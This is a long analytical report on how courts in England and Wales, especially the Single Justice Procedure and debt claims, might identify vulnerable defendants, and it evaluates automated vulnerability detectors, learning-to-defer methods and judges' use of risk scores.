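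The Ministry of Justice at first expected to publish its response in 2025. That December, a minister promised it "in due course" in the Ministry of Justice's *Prosecutions* (2025). The SJP was still under review in September 2026, according to LBC's *Sadiq Khan convicted of failing to tax car he 'does not own'*. The following month, the Ministry of Justice's *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026) announced a large package of criminal court reforms but didn't mention the SJP.

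The check would probably have helped all four defendants, because each file contained a letter. It would not help someone who never replied and had no relative to write for them. A prosecutor with thousands of letters to read might also start skimming them, although even a quick reading should catch a line like "my father has Alzheimer's".

The procedure has also failed in a more basic way. Train companies had used it for offences it does not legally cover, and around 59,000 convictions had to be overturned after this came to light in 2024.

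### What each sign is worth

Software that looks for vulnerability in an online or paper process has six main places to look.

| Sign | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Tick-box for support needs | Someone recognises a need and is asking for help | Whether people who left it blank need help; whether the person has capacity |
| Free text | Illness, bereavement, confusion or danger, often with dates | Whether the account is accurate or complete |
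| Missed deadline | No reply arrived in time | Why |
| Contradictory replies | The person may not have understood the question | Whether the cause is illness, language or a bad form |
| Repeated contact | Distress, memory trouble or an unanswered question | Which of these it is |
| A third party's letter | Facts the person can't supply | Whether the writer is right, has authority to act, or has interests of their own |

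Missed deadlines are the easiest sign for software to detect, but they are also the hardest to interpret. In August 2026, a magistrate convicted the Mayor of London, Sadiq Khan, of keeping an untaxed car after no plea arrived. The DVLA had sent its letters to the wrong building, and the car wasn't his. LBC's *Sadiq Khan's car tax conviction is withdrawn* reports that the DVLA later withdrew the prosecution. A missed deadline is a reason to find out whether the papers arrived and whether the person is all right, but it doesn't justify recording that they are ill.

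Contradictions deserve more attention than they usually get. The widow pleaded guilty but wrote that she had never meant to avoid the tax, had kept the car at home and found official letters hard to follow in her second language. Good intentions may be no defence to a car-tax charge, but somebody should have checked that she understood her plea. She didn't mention a diagnosis in her letter, so a search for the names of illnesses would miss it.

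Illness can also lead people to write inaccurate things about themselves. The man in Derby had told a doctor during an assessment that he was still driving, although according to his brother he hadn't driven that year. If he had filled in the court's form himself, he might have written the same thing without any sign of confusion.

HMCTS, the court service, already uses "case flags" to tell staff about needs that somebody has reported, such as an adjustment, a screen in the courtroom or the use of Welsh. In 2024 it was improving these flags in its civil systems and developing a process to highlight requests for adjustments automatically in employment tribunals. Both make staff less likely to overlook a request, but they can't help a person who hasn't made one.

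### Why people don't tell the court

Harrison, Lemmon and colleagues (2024), in *HMCTS Reform Evaluation*, interviewed 120 people for the fullest official research on vulnerable court users in England and Wales. They chose people who had characteristics such as disability, homelessness or money trouble and who had found their legal problem hard to manage. A quarter had dealt with the problem outside the courts.

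The study treats vulnerability as the result of a person and a system interacting in a way that raises the risk of harm. A woman with an anxiety disorder might cope well with a short form but not with 40 pages of legal terms and an opponent who has a lawyer. On this view, a court can't tell whether someone is vulnerable from a medical record alone, and it can make people vulnerable by designing a process badly.

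Many of those interviewed hadn't known at first that their problem was a legal one, and they understood little about how a case would proceed. None of them knew that they could contact the court service's support centres with questions. Most turned to charities or to friends who had been to court before, so whether they got help depended largely on luck. The fact that a defendant hasn't called is therefore poor evidence that they are coping. People can't easily disclose an illness to an office they have never heard of, or see why a court would want to know about it.

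Fear of the consequences is another reason people don't disclose a mental-health problem. Gulati (2026), in *Court psychiatric reports can lead to lifelong consequences for minor offences*, argues, in the Irish context, that people don't speak freely without medical confidentiality. A letter to a court offers less confidentiality than a conversation with a doctor, and the writer may not know whether the other side or a journalist will read it. The reports about the four SJP defendants quote their letters at length, though without naming them. Many of the people Harrison and colleagues interviewed preferred paper because it left a record, which is reassuring as proof of posting but perhaps less so when the letter discloses a diagnosis.

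Under the SJP, a defendant who wants the magistrate to take an illness into account raises it with a guilty plea. Pleading not guilty leads to an ordinary hearing, which someone with severe anxiety may dread more than a conviction.

The illness can also prevent disclosure. Someone with dementia may forget receiving a letter, and someone with severe depression may see no point in explaining. People having a psychotic episode often don't believe they are ill. These people may need a reviewer most, and a better-worded question on the form won't identify them.

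For the others, a court can make disclosure easier by asking what help they need instead of what condition they have. A person can answer "Would you like someone to go through this form with you?" without a diagnosis. The answer is enough for the court to arrange an adjustment, though a decision on capacity would still need medical evidence.

### What staff would notice in person

Court buildings in England and Wales offer sunflower-patterned lanyards to people with hidden disabilities. The lanyard shows staff that the wearer may need help or a little more time, without the wearer having to fill in a form or explain. A defendant who files a reply from home has no similar way to alert the court unless the reply form provides one.

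Staff in a courthouse also notice signs of vulnerability that nobody has decided to disclose. An usher might see a man ask three times which room he is in, or look to his brother before every answer. A magistrate who is unsure can ask him to explain in his own words what he is pleading guilty to, but he can submit a plea on a form without that check. Some signs that are visible on paper would be lost online. The 91-year-old's son underlined his father's birth year, 1934, on the form. An online form would record the year without the underlining, although software could be set to detect it. A relative or a chatbot may also tidy up the wording of a reply, which helps the defendant's case but removes the signs of confusion.

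Digital courts did not cause all of this loss. Before the SJP, people could already plead guilty to minor offences by letter. Somebody read the letter out in court, where a prosecutor would hear it if they attended. The SJP removed that reading in open court, but in many cases the defendant was already absent under the old procedure.

Harrison and colleagues also found in their interviews that people mostly liked fully remote hearings, especially in less serious cases, and concluded that digital reforms weren't in themselves making vulnerability worse. This finding doesn't carry over to decisions made on paper, because a judge in a video hearing can still watch someone's face and ask questions. People can also find a process convenient even when nobody notices that they need help. The study relied on people who could describe their legal problem in a long interview, which probably left out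 many of the most unwell.

Help with online forms may restore some of the chances to notice vulnerability that a paper process loses. HMCTS pays for a service that supports people who struggle to get online, and by 2024 the service covered both the SJP and online money claims. A helper who spends half an hour with a defendant may notice that he can't remember the beginning of a question when he reaches the end. The court will find out only if the helper has somewhere to record this and the defendant agrees.

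## Detecting vulnerability automatically, and the errors it makes

When no usher, helper or relative is there to notice that a defendant is struggling, software can look for signs in what the person has written. The main kinds of detector use keyword lists, classifiers trained on labelled text, language models that apply written criteria, or scores calculated from a person's records. Most of the evidence about them comes from outside the courts, in studies of social-media posts, phone messages, crisis chats and benefit claims.

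Every method of detecting vulnerability needs a set of correct answers, called labels, for testing and usually for training too. These labels may come from a doctor's diagnosis, a questionnaire the person filled in, or a reader's opinion of the text. A detector can only learn to match its labels, so one trained on readers' opinions learns which messages sound worrying and can miss people who are very ill but whose messages don't sound that way.

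### Keywords, with and without weights

The simplest detector flags any message that contains a phrase from a list. In *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents*, Bloom, Treves and colleagues (2026) tested such a list on what American teenagers typed on their phones. To cover teenagers' slang and abbreviations, they adapted lists built for crisis services.

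Trained raters labelled 171,468 entries from 22 teenagers and found 749 that were related to suicide. The keyword list caught 86% of these, and 57% of its flags were correct. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini also caught 86%, but 36% of its flags were correct. When the thing sought is rare, even a low error rate can make most flags wrong. By my calculation from these figures, GPT-4o mini wrongly flagged only about 0.7% of the unrelated entries, yet those made up nearly two-thirds of its flags. GPT-4o mini is small and old, so this comparison doesn't show that keyword lists beat current language models.

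The category "related to suicide" also includes many different kinds of entry. Staff read all 8,247 entries that the list had flagged in one large group of teenagers, and judged 4,399 of them to be related to suicide. About 20% of those 4,399 were jokes or exaggeration, and only about 14.5% expressed the writer's own current and serious suicidal thoughts or behaviour. That is roughly one in 13 of all the flagged entries.

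The UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits, uses keywords with weights. Its tool checks about 2 million messages a month from people on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to their case managers. According to DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages*, the software searches for set words and phrases, and a formula called logistic regression turns their weights into a probability that the message is urgent:

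p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + sum of weights))

Here b is a starting value, which is low when urgent messages are rare. Suppose b is −5, "can't cope" adds 2.5 and "hospital" adds 1.5 (all invented figures). A message with both phrases totals −1, which gives a probability of 27%. A message with only "hospital" totals −3.5, which gives 3%. With a threshold of 20%, the software flags the first message and not the second.

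In 2024 the real tool found 79.7% of urgent messages, and 15.3% of its flags were correct. The 79.7% may be too high, because the department trained the tool on messages marked as urgent by support staff, who had marked only messages containing particular keywords. If someone wrote "I won't be needing the money after Friday" and used none of the keywords, the data may record the message as not urgent, and a test against that data would then count the tool as correct for not flagging it.

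### Classifiers trained on other people's posts

A developer can train a classifier on thousands of labelled texts instead of choosing phrases by hand. Kallstenius, Duvernoy and colleagues (2026), in *Ensemble of Domain-Specific Natural Language Processing and Large Language Models*, did this with 60,889 Reddit and Twitter posts in nine categories, including depression, attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and suicidal thoughts. The classifier put 91.9% of the test posts in the right category and missed 2% of those labelled suicidal. GPT-4o-mini without extra training got 58.7% right and missed 32.5% of the suicidal posts.

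Most of the labels came from the forum where a post appeared or from what its author claimed. A post from an autism forum was labelled as autism, whoever wrote it. As Kallstenius and colleagues acknowledge, high accuracy on such data shows that a model can tell online communities apart by their language, not that it can diagnose anyone. The labelling may also explain part of GPT-4o-mini's low score, since a doctor who had never visited the forums might also struggle to guess whether a post about exhaustion came from the stress forum or the depression forum. Defendants don't write to a court the way people write on forums, so the classifier could lose much of its advantage there.

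Its results also varied by condition. It recognised 98% of the suicidal posts but only 66% of those about ADHD, and it classified a quarter of the ADHD posts as normal. This matters to a court because ADHD can make it very hard to read a long form and meet a deadline.

An annual competition called eRisk sets a harder task. In 2025, systems read the Reddit discussions of 909 users, one discussion at a time, and could raise an alert about a user at any point. *Overview of eRisk at CLEF 2025* (Parapar, Perez and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best entry found 94% of the 102 users in the depressed group, typically after eight discussions, and that 77% of its alerts were correct. Several other entries found every depressed user by raising an alert about everybody, so 11% of their alerts were correct.

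The depressed users had taken part in nearly 400 discussions each on average, whereas a defendant may send the court one short reply. A single discussion was enough for the best entry to pick out the clearest cases, as the ten users it ranked highest for risk were all depressed. But its ranking of the top hundred scored only 0.58 out of 1, compared with 0.83 after 100 discussions.

CLPsych, a workshop on language technology and clinical psychology, runs a competition with more detailed tasks. In *CUNY at CLPsych 2026*, Ziaei Bideh, Job and colleagues (2026) describe tasks that include identifying a writer's dominant states of mind in each post and finding when the writer's mood changed across a series of posts. Their system used a majority vote of three language models and came first on states of mind. Its F1 score was 0.44, and the best score for moments of change was 0.60 (*psytechlab at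 CLPsych 2026*, 2026). Even the best entries did rather badly at detecting changes in mood, and a court would be asking for something similar if it wanted software to tell it whether a defendant had become more unwell since the claim began.

Diagnoses make better labels than forum names. *Text-Based Depression Estimation Using Machine Learning With Standard Labels* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) pooled results from 15 models that used either clinicians' diagnoses or a standard nine-question depression form as labels. The correlation between the models' predictions and the labels was 0.69 for diagnoses and 0.50 for the form. This may be because clinicians' judgments are more consistent, but the studies also used different kinds of text, and a patient's answers to a doctor's questions about symptoms are probably easier to classify than a diary. The pooled figures may be somewhat high, because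 the review left out older papers with few citations.

### Giving a language model the criteria

A language model doesn't need labelled training examples if someone writes down what to look for. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, had Mixtral, an open model, apply a 16-item suicide-risk scale to 100 cases from a German crisis chat service for young people. The model marked each item as present or absent. Five items, including hopelessness and a recent loss, count for 3 points each and the others for 1. A total of 5 to 8 means moderate risk.

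A recently widowed defendant would probably get 3 points for the loss, 1 for being widowed and 1 for the stress of being sued. That makes 5, or moderate risk, before the defendant has written anything about how they feel. The scale measures known risk factors and doesn't give the probability that a particular person will attempt suicide.

The correct answers in this test were the majority opinion of four counsellors, with a tie counted as "absent". If two counsellors noticed signs of hopelessness and two didn't, a model that flagged them would be marked wrong. Experts also make mistakes. In an earlier comparison that Thomas and colleagues cite, clinicians predicting suicide plans found 53% of cases, and 70% of their positive predictions were right. GPT-4 found 62% of cases, and 60% of its positive predictions were right.

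Examples can help a model that works from written criteria, but training a classifier sometimes helps more. The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* describes a study in which hospital patients completed unfinished sentences. For depression, a language model had an AUROC of 0.72 with no examples and 0.75 with a few, while a classifier trained on numerical representations of the text reached 0.84. For suicide risk, both methods scored about 0.73. Kallstenius and colleagues also cite evaluations in which general language models failed to recognise suicide risk when people expressed it indirectly, as many would in a letter to a court.

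Another approach is to have a language model interview the person. In the 2026 eRisk competition, systems interviewed 20 people, each simulated by a small language model, and estimated their scores on a standard depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 63. The rules banned direct questions about depression. Gong and Guecha (2026) report in *DS@GT ARC at eRisk 2026* that the top two teams on the main measure, including their own, each placed 11 of the 20 in the correct severity band (minimal, mild, moderate or severe).

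Their system made its clearest mistake on a simulated person with a true score of 6, which is minimal. One version gave 28 and another averaged 20, both moderate scores. They blame the difficulty of getting frank answers from characters designed to deflect. Another character said "definitely harder on myself" in one interview and denied it in the next. Real people's answers also change from day to day, although they may not change in the same way as these characters' answers.

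### Scores from records

The fourth method doesn't need the person to write anything. The US Department of Veterans Affairs' REACH-VET programme uses data from health records to identify veterans at higher risk of suicide for closer follow-up. Levy, Levis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Evaluation of Pretrained Large Language Models for Suicide Risk Prediction*, examine how language models might add information from clinicians' notes.

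The label for such a score is usually an event, such as a recorded suicide attempt or a death. An event is firmer evidence than a reader's opinion, but the label misses attempts that nobody recorded, and someone who never sees a doctor has almost no record to score. The score also measures only the risk of that event, so a man with dementia might score low for suicide risk and still be unable to defend a claim.

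A debt court rarely has health records and would need a very good reason to collect them. It could build a vulnerability score from its own data, such as returned letters and missed deadlines, using "staff later arranged support" as the label. But software trained that way would learn to find people like those staff had already noticed, when the court needs it to find the people staff missed.

### The same detector at two rates of illness

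When 5% of the debt court's 10,000 defendants are vulnerable, its detector flags 1,350 files, and about 30% of the flags are correct. Now suppose that the court is looking only for defendants too ill to take part at all, and that they make up 1% of the total. With the same sensitivity (80%) and specificity (90%), the figures are:

correct flags = 100 × 0.80 = 80

false alarms = 9,900 × 0.10 = 990

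precision = 80 / 1,070, or about 7%

Precision falls because there are fewer people to find. This also affects better detectors, but less. The table applies two published results to the court's files: the best eRisk entry from 2025 and, from the review of chatbots, a language model used without extra training to detect depression in personal diaries. I derived their specificities from the published scores.

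| Detector | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags if 5% are vulnerable | Correct flags if 1% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt court's | 80% | 90% | 30% | 7% |
| Diary model | 93% | 76% | 17% | 4% |
| Best eRisk entry | 94% | 96% | 58% | 21% |

The last two rows are optimistic, because neither detector is likely to work as well on a reply to a debt claim. All three rows also assume that every defendant replies. If 200 of the 500 vulnerable defendants never reply, and the detector finds 80% of the 300 who do, it finds 240 people, so its real sensitivity is 48%. A better language model won't raise that much.

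### Other languages and other ways of writing

A detector's average performance can hide poor results for some groups. The review *Computational methods for the identification of suicidal ideation* found that researchers relied heavily on English text and on Reddit and X, which makes it hard to know how well their methods work in other languages or on other platforms. The German crisis-chat study included only female users, partly because they made up more than 85% of the service's contacts. DWP accepts that unusual spelling may mislead its message tool.

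None of the studies above breaks down its main accuracy figures by dialect or ethnic group, so a court would have to test this itself. The test would need more cases than the court might expect. If 25 of the 500 vulnerable defendants write in a second language and the detector finds 20 of them, its measured sensitivity for that group is 80%, but the true figure could plausibly be between 59% and 93%.

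People also describe the same illness in different terms. Gong and Guecha found that when people complained about sleep and tiredness, their cheaper interviewing model tended not to ask about the feelings behind the complaints. It gave one simulated person an average of 15 points, while a more expensive model that asked about guilt and self-criticism gave 24. A defendant who mentions only headaches and poor sleep could get a low score for the same reason.

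### Reading the benefits department's post

DWP runs a second detector on "whitemail", its term for roughly anything that arrives by post and isn't one of its own forms. DWP's *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* puts the volume at about 25,000 documents a day. The software converts each letter to text, including handwriting, removes personal details and checks for eight kinds of vulnerability, such as suicide and self-harm, domestic abuse, or problems with drugs and alcohol. It produces a daily, unranked list of possible cases, which an analytics team checks before passing them to the staff who deal with the claim or provide extra support.

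The scanner uses a version of BART, a Facebook language model that is tiny by current standards, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. To look for a theme, the software turns it into a statement, such as "this letter is about self-harm", and calculates the probability that the statement follows from the letter. If the probability is above a threshold, the letter goes on the list. Nobody has to label thousands of real letters first, which is a considerable advantage with material this private.

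The developers had barely tested the model on real letters before it went into use. They used at least 15 artificial documents for each theme, some public examples and two real letters with personal details removed. The department says the model handled its test data without failure. But even 15 correct answers out of 15 are compatible with a true error rate as high as 18%, and an artificial letter about self-harm probably mentions it more plainly than a real one.

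After launch, staff reviewed the scanner's output daily and adjusted the thresholds. The department says this improved precision, but it has published no figures for precision or sensitivity. Staff can identify false alarms by reading the flagged letters, but they can't find the letters the scanner missed that way.

The scanner has no role in decisions about benefits, and the department kept its existing procedures for handling post. A letter the scanner misses therefore still reaches a person, though perhaps later than it should.

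### Chatbots and users in crisis

Chatbot companies look for people in distress on a much larger scale. *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (Axios, 2025) reports that in September 2025 OpenAI began sending some conversations with signs of acute distress to its slower reasoning models, which it said applied safety guidelines more consistently. No person takes over the conversation, so this isn't the kind of deferral a court would need. OpenAI also planned to make it easier to reach emergency services and to let users name a trusted contact.

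A month later OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of weekly users, or 7 in 10,000, had conversations showing signs of psychosis or mania (The Star, *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations*, 2025). Among 10,000 users, the debt court's detector would find about 6 of those 7 and raise nearly 1,000 false alarms. A rate this low is also hard to estimate. If a detector wrongly flagged just 0.03% of users, those false flags could account for more than two-fifths of the 0.07%.

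OpenAI has published more about how ChatGPT responds to people in distress than about how many of them it detects. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports that an update cut unsatisfactory responses by 65 to 80 percent. Experts who compared the new GPT-5 with GPT-4o found a smaller drop of 39 to 52 percent, according to The Star. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* reports that the share of responses that followed OpenAI's rules rose from 27 to 92 percent for psychosis and from 77 to 91 percent for suicide.

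The rise for psychosis probably exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* says the company built its new mental-health tests around cases its existing models handled badly, and that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. If the 27% comes from those tests, it was bound to be low. OpenAI has released several newer models, so all these figures are best treated as a record of 2025.

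Detection has failed in practice too. OpenAI admitted in *Helping people when they need it most* that ChatGPT had sometimes produced content it should have blocked, usually because the classifier had underestimated how serious the conversation was. The company responded by adjusting the thresholds, which catches more of the serious cases but also causes more false alarms.

No court appears to have published an evaluation of software that detects vulnerability. The two DWP tools are the closest comparison, but people may be more open when writing to a case manager about their own benefits than when replying to a lender's claim.

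### Privacy and the law

People who write to a court about a debt haven't asked for a psychological assessment. The Independent reported in January 2025 that a DWP assessment of the letter scanner concluded that people whose letters it scanned did not need to know about it. A charity objected that the letter writers hadn't consented.

The department's scanner does more than a clerk who opens a letter. The clerk would also notice signs of illness, and the writer sent the letter to be read, but a clerk doesn't normally check every letter for signs of eight problems and put the writer on a list. The scanner removes names, which protects people if the list leaks. Staff can still use the reference number to find the person, so the department is still labelling them.

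European data-protection law forbids processing health data unless an exception applies, and EU judges have extended the rule to sensitive facts that someone could infer from ordinary information. Consent is one exception. Another covers courts acting in their judicial capacity, so a judge doesn't need a defendant's permission to consider whether the defendant is well enough to take part in the proceedings. It is less clear that this exception covers software that scans every file before a judge is involved.

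The EU's AI Act has separate rules on emotion recognition, which it defines as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data such as a face or voice. It bans the practice in workplaces and education, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons, and treats it as high-risk elsewhere, including in court. The definition would cover software that inferred a defendant's emotions from their voice in a remote hearing, but not software that reads only the words of a letter.

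### Stigma, pretence and tidy prose

A flag could also harm the person it is meant to help. If the lender's lawyer learns that software has marked the defendant as possibly mentally ill, the lawyer may press for a quick settlement or suggest that the defendant's memory is unreliable. A judge who sees the flag may give the defendant's evidence less weight without intending to. Most flags are wrong, so many of the people affected wouldn't have the condition.

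The court could send the flag to a support officer instead, and keep it out of the file that the judge and the lender read. The officer would contact the defendant, and the judge would learn only what the defendant agreed to share or what a doctor's report later established. If the officer suspects that the defendant lacks the mental capacity to run the case, however, the judge has to know, and the lender is normally entitled to respond to anything that affects the outcome. The judge can then order a proper assessment rather than rely on the software's flag.

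People may also worry about what else an authority will do with the flags. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reported in November 2026 that the department was testing a model to choose which claims its staff should check for fraud and error. It quotes researchers who say that earlier DWP tools disproportionately picked out disabled and older people. The report doesn't suggest that the new model uses vulnerability flags, but a claimant who has read about the earlier tools may still decide not to mention an illness. A rule that the flags can be used only for support would help if people trusted it.

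Some people hide distress, and others could exaggerate it. In the phone study, teenagers sometimes typed reassurances that they were safe, and a reader can't always tell whether such a message is true. A detector that reads only text will miss a distressed defendant who writes "all fine now, sorry for the trouble". Faking distress would be easy once people knew which phrases raised a flag, but they would gain little if the flag led only to an offer of help. If the flag paused the case, some defendants would use it to delay the proceedings. A few weeks' delay may still do less harm than a default order against someone in hospital.

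If a defendant has a chatbot write the reply, it will keep any facts the defendant mentioned, such as a hospital stay, but not the signs of confusion. The chatbot's provider may have detected signs of distress during the conversation, but the court has no access to that information and probably shouldn't have it.

### Asking everyone

The eRisk systems had to estimate a questionnaire score without asking about depression, but a court is free to ask. A detector whose labels come from questionnaires predicts what people would say if asked, and asking them is usually simpler. Including a question about needing help on every form also avoids secret inference and treats everyone alike.

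Asking defendants whether they need help reaches a different group from automatic detection. Suppose that 300 of the debt court's 500 vulnerable defendants reply, and 150 of those tick a box for help. If the text detector finds 80% of the other 150, it adds 120 people, for a total of 270. In practice it would probably add fewer, because people who don't ask for help may also write less about their difficulties. Neither method can find the 200 who never reply.

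For those 200, the court could have someone check for vulnerability just before it makes an order. DWP seems to have tried something similar. In a letter threatening legal action, Public Law Project (2024) described guidance that appeared to require staff to carry out "vulnerability checks" on claims flagged by automated processes before suspending any payment. Public Law Project also doubted that the checks were protecting people. Still, the timing makes sense, because a phone call or visit at that stage goes only to people who are about to lose something. It also doesn't depend on their having written anything.

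Software that reads replies is easiest to defend when its flags can only lead to more help. DWP's message tool comes close to this. Staff still read and answer every message, and they can add or remove flags, so an unnecessary flag mostly gets a routine message answered sooner. But about 85% of the messages flagged in 2024 weren't urgent, and other people waited while staff dealt with those first.

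In the debt court, a flag could lead to a call offering help with the form. The 950 people flagged by mistake could decline, and the 100 whom the detector missed would be treated as they were before the court bought it, as long as the court kept its other safeguards. If staff stopped reading unflagged replies closely because the software had already checked them, those 100 people would be worse off than without the detector.

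## What happens when a person receives the case

Deferring a claim only helps if the judge who receives it decides it better than the software would have. The judge may learn something at a hearing that isn't in the file. But a judge with a few minutes for a 55-page file may miss an error that the software would have caught, and a judge who starts from the software's draft may simply approve it.

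### Routing cases by who is likelier to be right

Chow's rule assigns reviewers a single error rate, as if judges found every deferred claim equally hard. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced **learning to defer** in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), a method that estimates the reviewer's chance of error case by case. They reasoned that it may be better for the model to decide, even when it is unsure about a group of people, if the judge is even less accurate about them or biased against them.

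The aim is to minimise the errors of the software and the reviewer together:

total error = average of [(1 − d) × s + d × h]

Here d is 1 if the software defers the case and 0 if it clears the case, s is 1 if the software's answer is wrong, and h is 1 if the reviewer's answer is wrong. The best rule is to defer whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the software.

If the debt court's software is 70% sure about a claim that depends on the time limit for suing, and judges get such claims right 90% of the time, it should defer to a judge. If it is 80% sure about a claim that depends on a long interest calculation, which hurried judges get right only 75% of the time, it should decide the claim itself, even though the claim would have gone to a judge under the court's 90% threshold.

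The software learns to predict outcomes and to route cases at the same time. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) explain why, using an example of two groups of cases that are too different for one simple model to handle. A model trained to do well on average performs poorly on both. If the expert is reliable on one group, the model should hand those cases over and specialise in the other.

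They also found a practical way to train such a model, which is to treat "defer" as an extra outcome. For each past case, training reduces

loss = −log P(correct outcome) − m × log P(defer)

where m is 1 if the reviewer got that case right and 0 otherwise. With enough data, this leads to the best rule. In the time-limit claim, the chances are 70% for "grant", 30% for "refuse" and 90% for the judge being right. The model divides each by their total of 1.9, which gives 37% for "grant", 16% for "refuse" and 47% for "defer". "Defer" scores highest, so the claim goes to a judge.

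Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, object to training the two parts together because the software never becomes good at the cases it is trained to hand over, so it will do badly on them if the reviewers are away. If two of a court's judges fell ill, for example, the court would be relying on its software for the claims the software handles worst.

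### The records a court would need

To learn when judges are more likely than it is to be right, the software needs three things for each past case: the file, the correct answer and the reviewer's answer. Courts usually have only the file and the judge's decision. If the court uses that decision as both the correct answer and the reviewer's answer, judges seem never to make mistakes, and the software learns to defer every case. Adding a fixed penalty for each review only reduces the method to Chow's rule.

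Madras and colleagues also found real judges' decisions hard to get, so they used another model to simulate the judge. They tested the method on records of about 11,000 American defendants, predicting who would reoffend. In one test they made the simulated judge unreliable about younger defendants by reversing 30% of its predictions for them. The software learned to defer fewer of these defendants' cases, and the best combinations of the two were more accurate than either alone. However, the simulated judge also had data on which defendants had gone on to commit violent offences, which no real judge could know.

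A court could get independent answers by having other people decide old cases again. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues did this for 188 Los Angeles debt cases in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026). At least three law students checked each file against the legal requirements, and the majority answer counted as correct. At 14 minutes per check, that comes to more than 130 hours. The questions were also fairly narrow, such as whether the evidence supported the date of the last payment. Establishing whether a pay cut was "unreasonable" would be much harder.

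Routing claims among several judges takes even more data, because most methods need every judge's decision on every past case. Alves and colleagues' method needs only one reviewer's decision per case. It reduced the cost of errors by an average of 8.4%, but the reviewers were nine simulated fraud analysts. A court that used it would have to keep a record of each judge's accuracy, which the judges might well resist.

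### More files than hours

Suppose the debt court relaxes its threshold so that it defers 2,000 claims a year for uncertainty instead of 3,000. The vulnerability detector still flags 1,350. If it flags deferred claims at the same rate as other claims, 270 of the flagged claims are already being deferred, so judges receive 3,080 files. At half an hour each, these take 1,540 hours a year.

If the court has only 1,000 hours, judges can read 2,000 files. Reading the 1,350 flagged ones first takes 675 hours and leaves time for 650 others, so nobody reads the remaining 1,080 uncertain claims. The simplest fix is to lower the threshold until the work fits and let the software clear those claims. The court would be making this change because it has fewer judges, although a wrong order does as much harm as before. If the software is wrong about a fifth of the claims, the court issues 216 wrong orders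 that it previously considered worth preventing.

The court could instead keep its threshold and have judges read faster, at just under 20 minutes a file. This looks better in an annual report because every deferred claim still reaches a person. But reading time can fall much further. Worledge and colleagues estimate that the Los Angeles court's attorneys spend four minutes on each debt case, in which they have to check over a dozen requirements.

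Some newer methods include the queue in the decision. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, compare the expected harm of a wrong answer with the full cost of adding one more case to the queue, including the delay to others. The software defers when

accuracy at this confidence level < 1 − q/w

where w is the cost of a wrong answer and q is the cost of adding the case. If w is 10 and q is 1 when the queue is short, the threshold is 90%. If a backlog raises q to 3, it falls to 70%. When the queue is full, the software can't defer at all.

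This method is efficient, but a defendant whose claim scores 80% would have it decided by a judge in a quiet week and by an automatic order in a busy one. The method suits services that have to answer immediately. A court can let a claim wait, and waiting usually harms a defendant less than a wrong order does, although this might not be true for someone waiting for benefits.

Other methods account for reviewer fatigue. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates a reviewer whose accuracy rises over the first few cases and then falls as the reviewer handles more. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, peaks at 100% and declines towards 70%. The method sets both an upper and a lower limit on the reviewer's share of cases. A lower limit could be useful in court, since judges who rarely see a type of case may become less skilled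 at deciding it.

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) describes software that tracks whether a reviewer's recent answers were right. The paper cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity fell from about 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning, but its own experiments used simulated experts. A court would struggle to tell the software which rulings were right, because it may not find out that one was wrong until an appeal succeeds the following year, and most defendants in small debt cases never appeal. Also, if a judge is too tired to decide properly by four o'clock, most people would want the court to shorten the day's list rather than give the remaining cases to software.

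### What judges do with a risk score

The best field evidence on judges and software comes from bail hearings. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges could release a defendant on a signed promise to return or require a cash deposit. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases from a trial that gave judges a risk score and a recommendation in randomly selected hearings. The score used the defendant's age and nine factors from their criminal history.

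Judges' decisions matched the recommendation in 75.5% of cases when they received it and 69.9% when they didn't. The recommendation therefore had some influence, but judges who received it still went against it in about a quarter of cases. Receiving it didn't change their error rate, where an error meant requiring cash from someone who would have behaved well without it, or releasing someone who then missed court or was arrested again. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found signs that judges became more lenient towards women and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky.

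Following the recommendation every time would have been worse than leaving the decision to judges, mainly because the recommendation was too often cash bail. In 20.7% of the cases that judges decided without the recommendation, the judge chose release where the recommendation would have been cash bail. In only 9.4%, the judge chose cash bail where the recommendation would have been release.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, reached a much less favourable conclusion about judges. They studied bail decisions in a large mid-Atlantic city, made between October 2016 and March 2020 according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so a judge couldn't do better or worse just by being strict or lenient.

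When overriding the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than it would have, and nearly 70% did no better than chance. On average, overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The two studies are more compatible than they seem. In Wisconsin, the recommendation did badly partly because its cut-off was too harsh. Comparing judges and the algorithm at the same release rate removes that problem and tests only which is better at telling risky defendants from safe ones. An algorithm can rank defendants well and still recommend cash bail for too many of them. The studies also looked at different tools in different places.

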